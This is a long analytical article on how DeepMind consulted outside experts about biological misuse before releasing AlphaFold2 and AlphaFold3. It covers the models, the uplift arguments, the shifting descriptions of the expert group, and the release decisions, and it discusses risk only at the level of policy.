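# DeepMind's external biosecurity consultations for AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3

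## What AlphaFold predicts and why misuse was a question

AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 are artificial intelligence (AI) models that predict the three-dimensional shapes of biological molecules. They come from DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and called Google DeepMind since 2023. DeepMind released AlphaFold2 in 2021 and AlphaFold3 in 2024, and before each release it asked outside experts whether the model could help someone cause biological harm. The risk depends largely on what a person can do with a predicted shape and how much work they would still have to do to cause harm.

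### Proteins and the prediction problem

Proteins carry out most of the functions of a living cell. Haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, insulin regulates sugar, and antibodies help fight infection. Each protein is a chain of smaller units called amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. An organism's DNA specifies their order, called the protein's sequence. Stretches of the chain coil into helices or line up into sheets, which pack together. Amino acids far apart in the sequence can therefore end up close together, as Heber explains in *From gaming to cutting-edge biology* (2021).

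A protein's function depends heavily on the shape it folds into, because the shape determines which other molecules it can bind to. Small changes can matter a great deal. Google DeepMind gives the example of haemoglobin, whose structure helped researchers understand how a single mutation causes sickle-cell anaemia. Drug developers also want protein structures, because many drugs work by binding to a protein and changing how it behaves.

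Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take years and needs equipment worth millions of dollars. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures, then held around 170,000 structures, against 180 million known protein sequences. Human proteins had been studied far more than most, yet *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments had determined the structure of just 17% of the amino acids in them.

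Structure prediction means computing a protein's shape from its sequence, or another molecule's shape from its chemical make-up. The chemist Christian Anfinsen argued in 1972 that a protein's sequence should in principle determine its shape, but computing that shape was difficult. Another scientist, Cyrus Levinthal, had estimated that a typical protein could fold in 10^300 ways, far too many for any computer to try one by one.

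### What AlphaFold2 takes in and gives out

AlphaFold2 avoids that search by using patterns in known proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes its inputs: the protein's sequence, the aligned sequences of evolutionarily related proteins, and the known shapes of a few relatives where any exist. Related proteins help because evolution tends to preserve shape. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across many species are probably close together in the folded protein.

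The network uses this to build a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, which it refines over many rounds. The entries have to be geometrically consistent, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. A second part of the network then places each amino acid in space, and the whole process runs again on its own output. DeepMind trained a first version on structures from the Protein Data Bank and used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other sequences. It then trained the final version on a mix of three quarters predictions and one quarter experimental structures. The network outputs coordinates for every atom except the hydrogens. For a protein of 384 amino acids, this takes about a minute on one graphics processor, plus the time to search the sequence databases.

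Along with the coordinates, AlphaFold2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called the pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*, a training page from Europe's public bioinformatics institute, explains how to read it. Above 90, both the backbone of the chain and the side groups attached to it are usually accurate. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right but some side groups are out of place. Below 50, that part of the protein may have no fixed shape, or it may have one that AlphaFold2 lacked the information to find.

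A high confidence score does not guarantee that a prediction is correct. Two parts of a protein can each score well while their position relative to each other is wrong, because the score covers only local structure. EMBL-EBI also describes a human protein, 4E-BP2, that forms a helix only when it binds to a partner. AlphaFold2 predicts the helix with high confidence for the protein on its own, and the bound form was in its training data. Anyone who relies on a prediction, for whatever purpose, still has reason to check it in a laboratory.

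The evidence that the method works came from a contest run outside DeepMind, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has been held every two years since 1994. Its organisers give teams the sequences of around 100 proteins whose shapes are not yet public, and independent scientists compare the teams' predictions with the experimental results. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) reports that AlphaFold2 matched laboratory accuracy on about two thirds of the proteins in the 2020 round, CASP14. Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold2, against 2.8 for the next best entrant. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

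AlphaFold2's accuracy fell substantially when the databases held fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it did much worse on proteins whose shape comes mostly from contact with chains unlike their own. It also didn't model most of the molecules that proteins touch inside a cell.

### What AlphaFold3 added

AlphaFold3 fills much of that last gap. Given a list of molecules, which can include proteins, DNA, RNA, small molecules such as drugs, and ions (electrically charged atoms), the model predicts how they all fit together. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report that the model beat specialised tools in nearly every category they tested. These predictions matter for biology because proteins act by binding to other molecules, and a predicted complex shows where and how they bind.

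Unlike AlphaFold2, AlphaFold3 uses diffusion in its final stage, a technique also used in AI image generators. It starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise step by step until a structure remains. As a side effect, AlphaFold3 can produce neat-looking structure in regions that have none, though it usually marks them as low confidence. It also predicts only still shapes, not how molecules move. Abramson and colleagues show this with cereblon, a protein that is open when alone and closed when a drug-like molecule binds to it. AlphaFold3 predicted the closed form in both cases.

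DeepMind built AlphaFold3 with its sister company Isomorphic Labs. In its founding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2021) described itself as a commercial Alphabet venture for AI drug discovery, led by Demis Hassabis, who remained DeepMind's chief executive. DeepMind's other partner, EMBL-EBI, is an intergovernmental research organisation near Cambridge, England, that hosts the public database of AlphaFold2 predictions. More than 20 member states fund it, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold transforms biology for millions around the world* (2022).

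The main dates are these:

- 30 November 2020: CASP's organisers announce AlphaFold2's results in CASP14.
- 15 July 2021: DeepMind publishes the AlphaFold2 paper and code. A week later the AlphaFold Database opens with about 350,000 structures, including those of nearly all human proteins, as announced in EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures* (2021).
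- 28 July 2022: The database grows from nearly 1 million structures to over 200 million. Hassabis (2022), in *AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe*, describes this as nearly every catalogued protein known to science. By September 2026 EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offered more than 260 million.
- 8 May 2024: The AlphaFold3 paper appears, and with it AlphaFold Server, a free website on which researchers can run the model for non-commercial work without holding a copy.
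- 11 November 2024: DeepMind releases AlphaFold3's code and, for academic use, its model weights, the learned numbers without which the code cannot make predictions. The date comes from an update to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024), and Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Addendum*, confirmed the code release later that month. Anyone can download the code. For the weights a researcher has to apply, and the request form, Google's *AlphaFold 3*, reserves the decision to the company's sole discretion.

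### Prediction and design

A structure predictor takes a molecule from the user and returns its predicted shape. A biodesign tool is an AI model that proposes new molecules. The user specifies a property, such as a surface that will bind to a given target, and gets back molecules that might have it, often ones that don't exist in nature. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins, is a well-known example.

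AlphaFold3 generates positions for atoms that the user has already chosen. It does not propose new molecules, though it is easily mistaken for a tool that does, because engineers call diffusion models like it "generative".

Designers nevertheless have good reason to want a predictor. A biodesign tool can generate thousands of candidate sequences, most of which will not fold as intended, and making and testing each one in a laboratory takes time and money. A designer can run the candidates through a predictor first and discard those whose predicted shape is wrong, or can repeatedly change a sequence slightly, predict its shape again, and keep the changes that help. Abramson and colleagues credit AlphaFold2 with a huge range of uses in protein "modelling and design". Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold3 with its own models to design drugs, and in February 2026 it presented a successor system whose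 stated purpose is to bridge the gap between structure prediction and drug discovery.

Researchers who study the risks disagree on whether a structure predictor like AlphaFold counts as a design tool. The biosecurity researcher Sandbrink (2023) introduced the term "biological design tools" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* for systems that train on biological data and "can help design new proteins or other biological agents". The tools he gives as examples all propose new proteins. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) adopted his definition in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* and listed AlphaFold2 under it. The words "can help" are broad enough to support either view. The label probably matters less for judging risk than how people combine the tools. AlphaFold does not design anything by itself, but using it with a biodesign tool saves some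 failed experiments, and an assessment of AlphaFold in isolation would miss that.

### Dual-use, uplift and baseline

Discussions of misuse often use the terms dual-use, uplift and baseline, which a navigation app can illustrate. The app is dual-use because people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends, such as getting an ambulance to a patient or a teenager to a party his parents have forbidden. Uplift is how much easier the app makes the forbidden trip compared with the baseline, which is whatever the teenager already had, such as a paper map, street signs, or a friend who knows the way.

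Uplift is meaningful only relative to a baseline. A navigation app seems indispensable compared with having no directions at all, but it saves only ten minutes compared with a decent paper map. Once five other free apps exist, a sixth adds almost nothing, and withdrawing it would stop nobody. None of these apps helps a teenager who has no car and cannot drive.

For a structure predictor, the baseline includes the experimental structures already in public archives, the scientific literature, and rival software. Moulange and colleagues estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source rival, would cost about $10,000 in rented computing at 2023 prices. Keeping one predictor private therefore achieves less than it might seem to. But if every developer compares a new model only with the previous one, each release can look like a small step even when the total increase in capability is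 large.

Measurements often lack a baseline. Sandbrink describes a one-hour exercise in which chatbots gave students with no scientific training information relevant to biological misuse. No second group tried the same task with an ordinary internet search, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots added.

### The worry and the usual reply

Sandbrink divides the general worry about AI in biology into two parts. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, might make existing knowledge accessible to many more people. Biodesign tools might let groups that are already skilled make something more harmful than they could before. AlphaFold is a specialist's tool, so it mostly raises the second concern. Moulange and colleagues add that accurate predictions reduce the time, money and expertise needed for experimental testing, whether the goal is a vaccine or a weapon.

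Sandbrink points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can remove its safeguards. The developer also cannot recall the copies, so the time to ask about misuse is before publication.

The usual reply is that a predicted structure is only a computer file. Someone still has to make the molecule, test whether it works as predicted, produce it in quantity and deliver it. Much of that depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and seldom write down. Moulange and colleagues accept that manufacture and delivery pose significant technical difficulties, and in 2023 they knew of no publicly recorded attempt to cause harm with these tools. Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative" the same year.

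This is a good answer for a novice attacker, but a weaker one for a state weapons programme or a well-equipped research facility, which already has the laboratory and the staff. Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come first from these better-equipped actors. Fewer failed experiments would reduce their laboratory work, which is supposed to be the hard part. The barrier may also fall over time. Sandbrink expected AI laboratory assistants to reduce the need for some kinds of tacit knowledge, such as undocumented tweaks to a procedure, but to have little effect on others, such as pipetting skill. He had more confidence in controlling the step from digital design to physical material by requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders.

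Both papers appeared two years after AlphaFold2. When DeepMind first asked outsiders about misuse, Sandbrink had not yet coined his term for design tools, and there was much less published argument to draw on.

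## Whom DeepMind consulted before releasing AlphaFold2

Because so little had been published on the subject, DeepMind consulted people directly. The fullest account of these consultations is *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), a company blog post from fourteen months after the release. Slides for a Nobel lecture (Jumper, 2024) list two of the post's five authors, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Pushmeet Kohli, as co-authors of the paper on human protein structures, so the two were partly describing a review of their own work.

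### How the consultation came about

In 2020, while preparing for CASP14, DeepMind realised that AlphaFold2 might solve the problem the contest set. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, staff then spent considerable time considering how AlphaFold might speed up research, what unintended consequences it might have, and how to share it responsibly. The project team consisted of machine learning researchers, biologists and engineers, and many of the opportunities and risks lay in areas where DeepMind "didn’t necessarily have strong expertise". DeepMind therefore sought input from "over 30 field leaders", aiming for a mix of expertise and backgrounds.

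Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) also give 2020 as the starting date in a later company document, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*. They recall that discussions of AI and biosecurity (protection against dangerous biological events, whether natural, accidental or deliberate) were rare then and often involved only a handful of people. Elsewhere they write that the biosecurity work began with "the first version of AlphaFold", which would put it earlier, since the original AlphaFold competed in CASP in 2018. They probably mean AlphaFold2, because they describe AlphaFold as first released in 2021.

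The conversations therefore took place sometime between the preparations for CASP14 and the release in July 2021. DeepMind has not given dates, so it is unclear whether it approached anyone before the contest results became public. Anyone it approached before then would have been judging a system whose accuracy the rest of the field had not yet seen.

The experts' role is also unclear. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues refer to "discussions", which suggests conversation more than testing. They don't say whether the experts met as a group or spoke to DeepMind individually, what DeepMind asked them, or whether they could try the model. Their input could have been anything from a half-hour phone call to a week spent working with AlphaFold2.

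### The Institutional Review Committee

DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee (IRC) reviewed the release internally. As of September 2022, it met every two weeks to evaluate the company's projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy staff. They could propose ways to widen a technology's benefits, suggest changing or slowing a line of research, and identify projects that needed more consultation outside the company. For AlphaFold2, the committee endorsed a release plan based on what the outside experts had told DeepMind.

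The IRC's name resembles that of the institutional review boards at American universities, which can stop a study on human subjects. It is unclear whether the IRC could stop a release. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues describe its role with softer verbs, writing that members "suggest" and "highlight" and that the committee "endorsed" the AlphaFold plan. They do not say whether the committee or the AlphaFold team first called for outside advice, or whether the committee already worked this way in 2020.

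Later accounts mention another internal body, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. Griffin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it had worked closely with the research teams since before the 2021 release, whereas Kavukcuoglu and colleagues had mentioned only the IRC. In *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*, Belias (2024), a policy manager at the company, described the council in nearly the same terms that the 2022 post had used for the committee. Both descriptions give the purpose as helping teams "pioneer responsibly and safeguard against harm". None of these authors explains how the two bodies are connected, so the council may be the old committee under a new name, or both may have existed in 2021.

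### How the description of the group changed

DeepMind's leaders have described the 30 or so experts at least five times, and the wording has changed. Hassabis mentioned them in July 2022, when announcing the expansion of the AlphaFold Database. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published a longer account in a September post. The next description appeared in TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023), a news article based on an email interview with Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer. Ibrahim had co-written the September post, so the article is not an independent source.

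Later descriptions of the consultation were worded more narrowly. Hassabis (2024) summarized it in one line on a slide for his Nobel lecture in December 2024, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*. Three months later, Hassabis (2025) said much the same thing in a lecture at Cambridge, *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*, according to a third-party transcript.

| Date | Source | Who the experts were | What DeepMind wanted from them |
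|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Hassabis | "more than 30 experts across biology research, security, ethics and safety" | Help in deciding how to share AlphaFold with the most benefit and least risk |
| September 2022 | Kavukcuoglu and colleagues | "over 30 field leaders across biology research, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights, and more" | Input on opportunities and risks outside its own expertise |
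| June 2023 | TNW | "over 30 leaders across fields ranging from biosecurity to human rights" | Answers on uses, unintended consequences and responsible sharing |
| December 2024 | Hassabis | "30+ biosecurity & bioethics experts" | To ensure that the benefits outweighed any risks |
| March 2025 | Hassabis | "over 30 biosecurity and bioethics experts" | To ensure that the benefits far outweighed any risks |

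The number stays at just over 30, so all five descriptions almost certainly refer to the same group. (The figure of more than 50 that Griffin and colleagues gave in 2024 covers AlphaFold's whole development and is not a revised count.)

The two descriptions from 2022 already differ a little. "Security" in July became the narrower "biosecurity" in September, and "ethics" became "bioethics". Security could also include protecting computer systems. DeepMind dropped "safety", which might have meant laboratory safety or AI safety, and added human rights. The phrase "and more" left room for fields that DeepMind did not name. Both lists still begin with biology research and describe a mixed group.

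By December 2024, the 30-plus people were all described as experts in biosecurity or bioethics, and biology research and human rights were no longer mentioned. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier account by Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in which experimental biologists advised DeepMind on confidence scores. Advising on how to use AlphaFold well in a laboratory doesn't require any knowledge of weapons. Some of those biologists may also have worked on biosecurity, but there is no evidence that all of them did.

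The simplest explanation is that the slide's wording was shorthand, since space was limited and an audience wondering about safety would care most about biosecurity and bioethics. But Hassabis used the same wording in the spoken lecture, where he had time for a fuller description. Someone who knew only the two lectures would picture a panel of specialists in biological risk and its ethics. The 2022 descriptions don't indicate how many people in the group were biosecurity specialists, and DeepMind has never given a breakdown.

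The breakdown matters because experts in these fields can answer different questions. A structural biologist can judge what a predicted shape is good for and how often it will mislead. A specialist in biological weapons knows more about where weapons programmes have struggled, and so whether better predictions would have helped them. A human rights expert may have useful views on who gains from a release but be unable to judge either point. DeepMind reported that the discussions had made it clearer that AlphaFold2 would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm. That conclusion is more credible if most of the 30 were qualified to assess it than if only two or three were and the others advised on something else.

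Griffin and colleagues recall that only a handful of people were discussing AI and biosecurity in 2020. If so, most of the biosecurity specialists with long experience of pathogens or arms control had probably not thought much about structure prediction before DeepMind asked them. They could still have judged it well, but they would have depended heavily on DeepMind's explanation of what the model could do, at a time when few people outside the company could have corrected it.

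The stated purpose of the consultation changed along with the membership. In July 2022, Hassabis presented it as a search for advice on how to share AlphaFold, which more or less assumes some form of release. In the later lectures, its purpose was to ensure that the benefits outweighed the risks, which sounds closer to a safety test that the model could have failed. The September 2022 post supports parts of both versions, describing a "cautious mindset" about harm at the start and experts who went on to argue strongly for free and widespread access. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not mention a threshold that AlphaFold2 had to meet, or a result that would have led DeepMind to withhold it.

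### Who the experts were

DeepMind has not published the names of the people it consulted, and none of them appears to have discussed the consultation publicly. Hassabis ended his Nobel lecture slides by thanking the AlphaFold team, the CASP community, the experimental biologists behind the Protein Data Bank, and the collaborators at EMBL-EBI, among others, but he did not include the risk advisers there, even as a group.

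DeepMind may have an ordinary reason for not naming the experts. Companies often promise confidentiality to get frank opinions, and a biosecurity specialist may not want it known that they discussed how someone could misuse a new tool. But without names, outsiders can't tell whether the experts had financial or professional ties to Google, or would agree with DeepMind's summary of their views.

Several organisations and scientists were publicly linked to AlphaFold2 at its launch, but as early users rather than as the unidentified advisers. The best known is the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit that develops treatments for diseases of poor countries. In July 2021, EMBL-EBI named it as an early partner that was already using AlphaFold in its research. Another was the Centre for Enzyme Innovation, which was trying to engineer enzymes that break down plastic. Research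 teams at the University of Colorado Boulder and the University of California San Francisco had also begun using the predictions to study antibiotic resistance and the virus that causes COVID-19.

These were scientific users. Their experience could show DeepMind whether the predictions helped with real problems, which is a separate question from whether someone could use the predictions to cause harm. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues likewise describe DNDi and the enzyme centre as research partners in an effort to support underfunded fields. People from these organisations may also have been among the 30, but no published account identifies them as such.

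The same caution applies to the scientists whose praise accompanied the launch, including the Nobel laureates Paul Nurse and Venki Ramakrishnan. The announcement presents their comments as feedback from the scientific community on the database, with no suggestion that they had assessed its risks.

### EMBL-EBI's part

EMBL-EBI is harder to classify because it was both a scientific partner and the public body that put the predictions online. The credits in Jumper's lecture identify four people who co-wrote the paper on human proteins as EMBL-EBI staff, including its director, Ewan Birney. Hassabis wrote in a July 2022 post that DeepMind had worked closely with the institute to design a database suited to biologists. The post mentions the consultation with the 30 experts separately. EMBL-EBI's documented contribution is therefore to the science and the database, and it is unknown whether any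 of its staff also advised on misuse.

The institute hosted a database open to anyone, so it had its own reason to ask the question. Whether it carried out a separate risk review is also unknown. The launch announcement does not mention one, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the announcement also does not mention DeepMind's consultation, which DeepMind says had already taken place.

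In the announcement, Edith Heard, director general of EMBL-EBI's parent organisation, EMBL, argued that it made sense for the predictions to be public because AlphaFold had learned from public data resources built by the scientific community. This is a good reason not to let one company keep the benefits to itself, but it has no bearing on whether the predictions could help someone cause harm, since public data can also have harmful uses. Any review that EMBL-EBI did carry out could not have replaced an independent assessment, because the institute had a long-standing commitment to open data and its own staff were among the authors.

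## What the AlphaFold2 experts advised and what DeepMind released

In November 2020, well before releasing AlphaFold2, DeepMind publicly promised to make the system and its predictions available to other scientists. It made the promise when CASP's organisers announced the contest results, according to *In giant leap for biology, DeepMind's A.I. reveals secret building blocks*, a Fortune article (Kahn, 2021). DeepMind has not dated its conversations with the 30 or so experts, so some or all of them may have taken place after that. Any experts it consulted after the promise were mostly advising it on how to share AlphaFold2, because withholding the system would have meant breaking its word.

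### Three themes

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues group the advice under three themes: harm, confidence scores and fairness.

DeepMind was cautious at first, worrying about both accidents and deliberate misuse, and about how AlphaFold might combine with existing technologies and later advances. Its discussions with experts made it more confident that the model would not make it "meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins", because many practical barriers remained, though future advances would need careful evaluation. Many experts argued strongly that free and widespread access would bring the greatest benefit.

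Experimental biologists explained that users needed a reliable confidence score for each part of a prediction, so they would know when to trust it and when to try another method. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to keep them.

The experts urged DeepMind to give hands-on support to poorly funded fields, such as research on neglected tropical diseases, so that the release would not widen gaps between groups of scientists.

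Only the advice on harm bears directly on biosecurity, and it is hard to tell from the post whose view it was. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues credit "many experts" with the case for open access and biologists with the advice on confidence scores, but they don't credit anyone with the conclusion about harm. They also don't say whether the experts agreed, so DeepMind could have based that conclusion on the unanimous view of a panel of biosecurity specialists or drawn it from mixed opinions.

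The conclusion is also narrower than it first appears. "Harm with proteins" plainly covers toxins, many of which are proteins, but it may not cover viruses and bacteria, which contain many proteins but cause disease as whole organisms. DeepMind has not explained what threshold "meaningfully" implies.

### The practical-barriers argument

DeepMind did not list the barriers it had in mind. A reasonable reconstruction of the argument has four premises:

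1. A predicted structure is information. Before it can hurt anyone, someone has to turn it into physical material that works, make enough of it and deliver it.
2. Those physical steps are difficult enough to stop most people who might want to cause harm.
3. AlphaFold2 does not make the physical steps easier.
4. A tool that leaves the hardest steps as they were does not make the whole task meaningfully easier.

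If all four are true, AlphaFold2 does not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm.

Other researchers describe the problem in similar terms. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) uses the phrase "biorisk chain" for the sequence from digital information to a living sample, then to testing and finally to release. Failure at any link stops the attempt. The physical steps have also remained difficult through several generations of AI. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026), which summarises a feature article in Nature, still describes the largest barrier as turning a digital design into a protein that works in the real world. Rosetta Commons is an alliance of laboratories that develop protein-modelling software, so its members have an interest in openness, but this point is not very controversial.

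AlphaFold2 doesn't make any single experiment easier, but it can reduce the number of experiments, so the premise most open to challenge is that it does not make the physical steps easier. For example, a project might need 20 rounds of making and testing a protein, at two weeks a round. If a predictor let the team rule out three quarters of those attempts in advance, the laboratory work would fall from 40 weeks to 10. These numbers are invented, and the real time saved would vary greatly between projects. DeepMind has not published an estimate.

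That saving matters only to people who can already do the laboratory work, and Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not say which kind of attacker the experts had in mind.

### How the answer could change

The barriers also depend on technology and information unrelated to AlphaFold, so they could fall over time even if AlphaFold2 stayed the same. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, point out that advances in DNA synthesis and gene editing were making it easier to build and alter biological agents, and that detailed published protocols can reduce the tacit knowledge a procedure requires.

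Policy can also raise barriers. In January 2024, two and a half years after AlphaFold2's release, the protein designer David Baker and the geneticist George Church called for manufacturers to screen and log all synthetic DNA. They wrote that this "would present a practical barrier" to making harmful molecules, as reported in the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024). They thought that an important barrier was still incomplete. An assessment that relies on practical barriers depends partly on governments and companies maintaining them.

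DeepMind's conclusion also concerns AlphaFold alone, although the company expected people to use it with other tools. Hassabis told Kahn in July 2021 that the open code would probably be most useful to researchers designing synthetic proteins. A year later Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, was considering a kind of reverse AlphaFold, a biodesign tool that would start from a structure and suggest a sequence to produce it, according to Kahn (2022), in *A.I. is rapidly transforming biological research*. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues list interactions with other technologies among DeepMind's early worries, but report no specific finding about them beyond the advice to evaluate future advances.

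That advice is sensible but limited. Evaluating a later tool can stop its release, but it cannot bring back AlphaFold2 if the two turn out to be dangerous in combination. Sandbrink, Alley and colleagues (2022) made a similar point in *Insidious Insights* about a more dangerous kind of software. They argued that sharing code for modifying the properties of certain viruses "irreversibly lowers the barrier" to enhancing them. They wanted developers to limit virus-engineering models to the least worrying viruses, such as those that cannot spread between people unaided, until there was a reliable way to restrict the code and training data to legitimate users.

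AlphaFold2 is a general scientific tool and much further removed from harm, so the case for withholding it was weaker. Open rivals such as RoseTTAFold also limited what DeepMind could have achieved by keeping its model private. Still, an irreversible decision ought to rest on a forecast of the tools that will exist over the following decade or so. The published reasoning is mostly a judgement about AlphaFold2 as it stood in 2021.

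### Open code and the interface DeepMind decided against

The release plan the IRC endorsed closely followed the advice on free access. DeepMind published two papers in Nature and released AlphaFold2's code, which anyone with basic programming skills could download and run. It also released a Colab notebook, a web page that runs code on Google's computers, where people could paste in a protein sequence and get a structure without installing anything. DeepMind and EMBL-EBI opened the AlphaFold Database, where users could look up predictions DeepMind had already made.

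Hassabis told Kahn that DeepMind's original idea was only an interface where researchers would submit sequences and receive predicted structures. The company later decided that it would have the broadest impact by running vast numbers of sequences itself and publishing the results. This became possible when AlphaFold2 needed only a few minutes for an average protein, and DeepMind realised that it could predict structures for every known protein. The first 350,000 predictions took about 48 hours.

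Hassabis's reasons were therefore reach and speed. In Kahn's account, he did not mention security as a reason to consider the interface or as a drawback of giving it up. But an interface would have had security advantages, because DeepMind could have recorded requests, refused some of them, and closed the service if later tools changed the risk. Smith and Sandbrink recommended this kind of arrangement in 2022 for code that could be misused. OpenAI had already done this in June 2020, when it offered its language model GPT-3 through an interface and limited access while it assessed the risks.

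However, the database may have been no riskier than an interface. It holds predictions for catalogued proteins, whereas an interface would accept any sequence, including newly invented ones, so a database alone would be less useful to someone trying to design something new. DeepMind gave up control by publishing the code, which handles invented sequences and runs on the user's own machine. Hassabis compared the interface only with the database, so it is unclear whether the interface plan would have kept the code private.

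If DeepMind thought of the database only after it had sped up the model, experts it consulted early on may have been considering a different release from the one that went ahead. But at least some of them probably discussed publishing ready-made predictions, since they advised DeepMind on which ones to keep.

DeepMind has been more selective about access to some later systems. In Patel's *Demis Hassabis*, a podcast interview from early 2024, Hassabis cited AlphaFold as an example of the company's support for open science. He then said he had heard no compelling answer to how developers of open general-purpose AI could stop bad actors from repurposing it. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes giving "trusted researchers" access to its latest AI systems for work on vaccines and other countermeasures. This change is consistent with the experts' advice to judge each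 advance separately. It doesn't show that opening AlphaFold2 was a mistake, because the later systems are different.

### Keeping the uncertain predictions

The advice on low-confidence predictions is the clearest case of the experts changing DeepMind's plans. By its own account, the company had been considering a different course from the one it took. The open release, by contrast, might have looked much the same without the experts, because DeepMind had already promised broad access.

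Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not explain why the experts thought these predictions so important, but the scientists' comments at the launch suggest two reasons. One is that an uncertain prediction can still help an experimenter. Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, a researcher on the AlphaFold team, told Kahn that predictions with only moderate confidence had helped laboratories solve structures they had been stuck on for years. Sometimes she heard of a success within a day of sending a prediction.

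The other reason to include low-confidence predictions is that a low score can itself be informative. AlphaFold2 assigned at least some confidence to 58% of its human protein predictions. Jumper noted that the remaining 42% was close to the estimated 40% of human proteins that are disordered, meaning that they have no fixed shape on their own. If a low score often indicates disorder, a drug developer can use it to avoid wasting time on a protein that will be hard to target.

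DeepMind showed the confidence scores in the database's three-dimensional pictures, prominently labelled high- and low-confidence regions, and took account of users with colour vision deficiency. EMBL-EBI's website also offered webinars and other support for interpreting the structures.

These measures protect people from honest mistakes, such as basing months of work on a badly predicted region. They do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because an accurate confidence score is just as useful to someone with bad intentions. Omitting the uncertain predictions would not have helped much either, because they are the least useful for designing anything and anyone could have regenerated them with the open code.

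### Help for underfunded fields

The advice on fairness corresponds to DeepMind's partnerships with DNDi, the neglected-disease non-profit, and the Centre for Enzyme Innovation. DNDi researchers had a molecule that killed the parasite behind leishmaniasis, a disease that kills up to 40,000 people a year, but they could not obtain the structure of the protein they thought the molecule attacked. Ben Perry of DNDi told Kahn that AlphaFold supplied a structure, which allowed the team to start a new drug discovery project. DeepMind later predicted structures for organisms that the World Health Organization had identified as priorities for neglected disease research, as Hassabis wrote in July 2022.

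The consultation's role in this is harder to determine. DNDi was testing AlphaFold before the database opened, so the experts may have prompted the partnership or merely encouraged DeepMind to continue it.

Smith and Sandbrink acknowledge that a gatekeeper that judges applicants by their institution's track record may shut out scientists who deserve access. Researchers in poorer countries, where neglected diseases are most common, would be among the most likely to be excluded. Open release avoids this problem, so the experts' advice on fairness gave DeepMind another reason to prefer it.

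### The 200-fold expansion

In July 2022, the AlphaFold Database grew to more than 200 million structures, and the number of species it covered rose from about 10,000 to around 1 million. DeepMind also offered the whole collection as a bulk download. It is unclear whether anyone carried out a new risk review beforehand. The only expert consultations Hassabis mentioned when announcing the expansion were those DeepMind held before the original release.

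Kavukcuoglu and colleagues include the larger database among the releases that the IRC endorsed. The committee may have looked at the expansion separately in 2022, or it may have approved a growing database in 2021. The second is plausible because DeepMind had planned the growth from the start. In *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world's hands*, the July 2021 launch post, Hassabis already expected the database to cover more than 100 million structures. The original experts may have known of this plan, but neither post mentions asking them about it.

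Anyone conducting a new review would have had something to consider, because the expansion gave most users a collection of predicted structures they could never have produced themselves. Predicting all 200 million at roughly a minute each would take one graphics processor about 380 years. The expansion probably added little for a person interested in a few particular proteins, who could already predict their structures with the open code.

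With a complete collection, people can search and compare structures across a large part of the living world. In his announcement, Hassabis described programs such as Foldseek, which quickly finds proteins similar in shape to a given one, and suggested that they could help researchers find useful proteins, such as ones that break down plastic. Jumper told Kahn that people were likely to run their own machine learning on the entire database. These uses are scientifically valuable, but they differ from looking up one protein at a time, so an assessment based on individual predictions would not automatically cover them.

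### Outside views at the time

Most of the public reaction to AlphaFold2 concerned its benefits. In two articles for Fortune, Kahn discussed drugs, plastics and basic biology at length but did not discuss deliberate misuse. Kahn did say in 2022 that the consequences of such a fundamental tool were hard to predict. Patrick Vallance, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, described the expanded database as a step towards preparing the world for pandemics.

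Smith and Sandbrink published the closest thing to an outside critique nine months after the release, but their paper does not mention AlphaFold. They thought openness in most areas of biology would improve defences against biological threats. They wanted tighter controls on access to a dangerous minority of research, and nearly all their examples involve pathogens or traits such as antibiotic resistance. A general structure predictor does not obviously belong in that minority.

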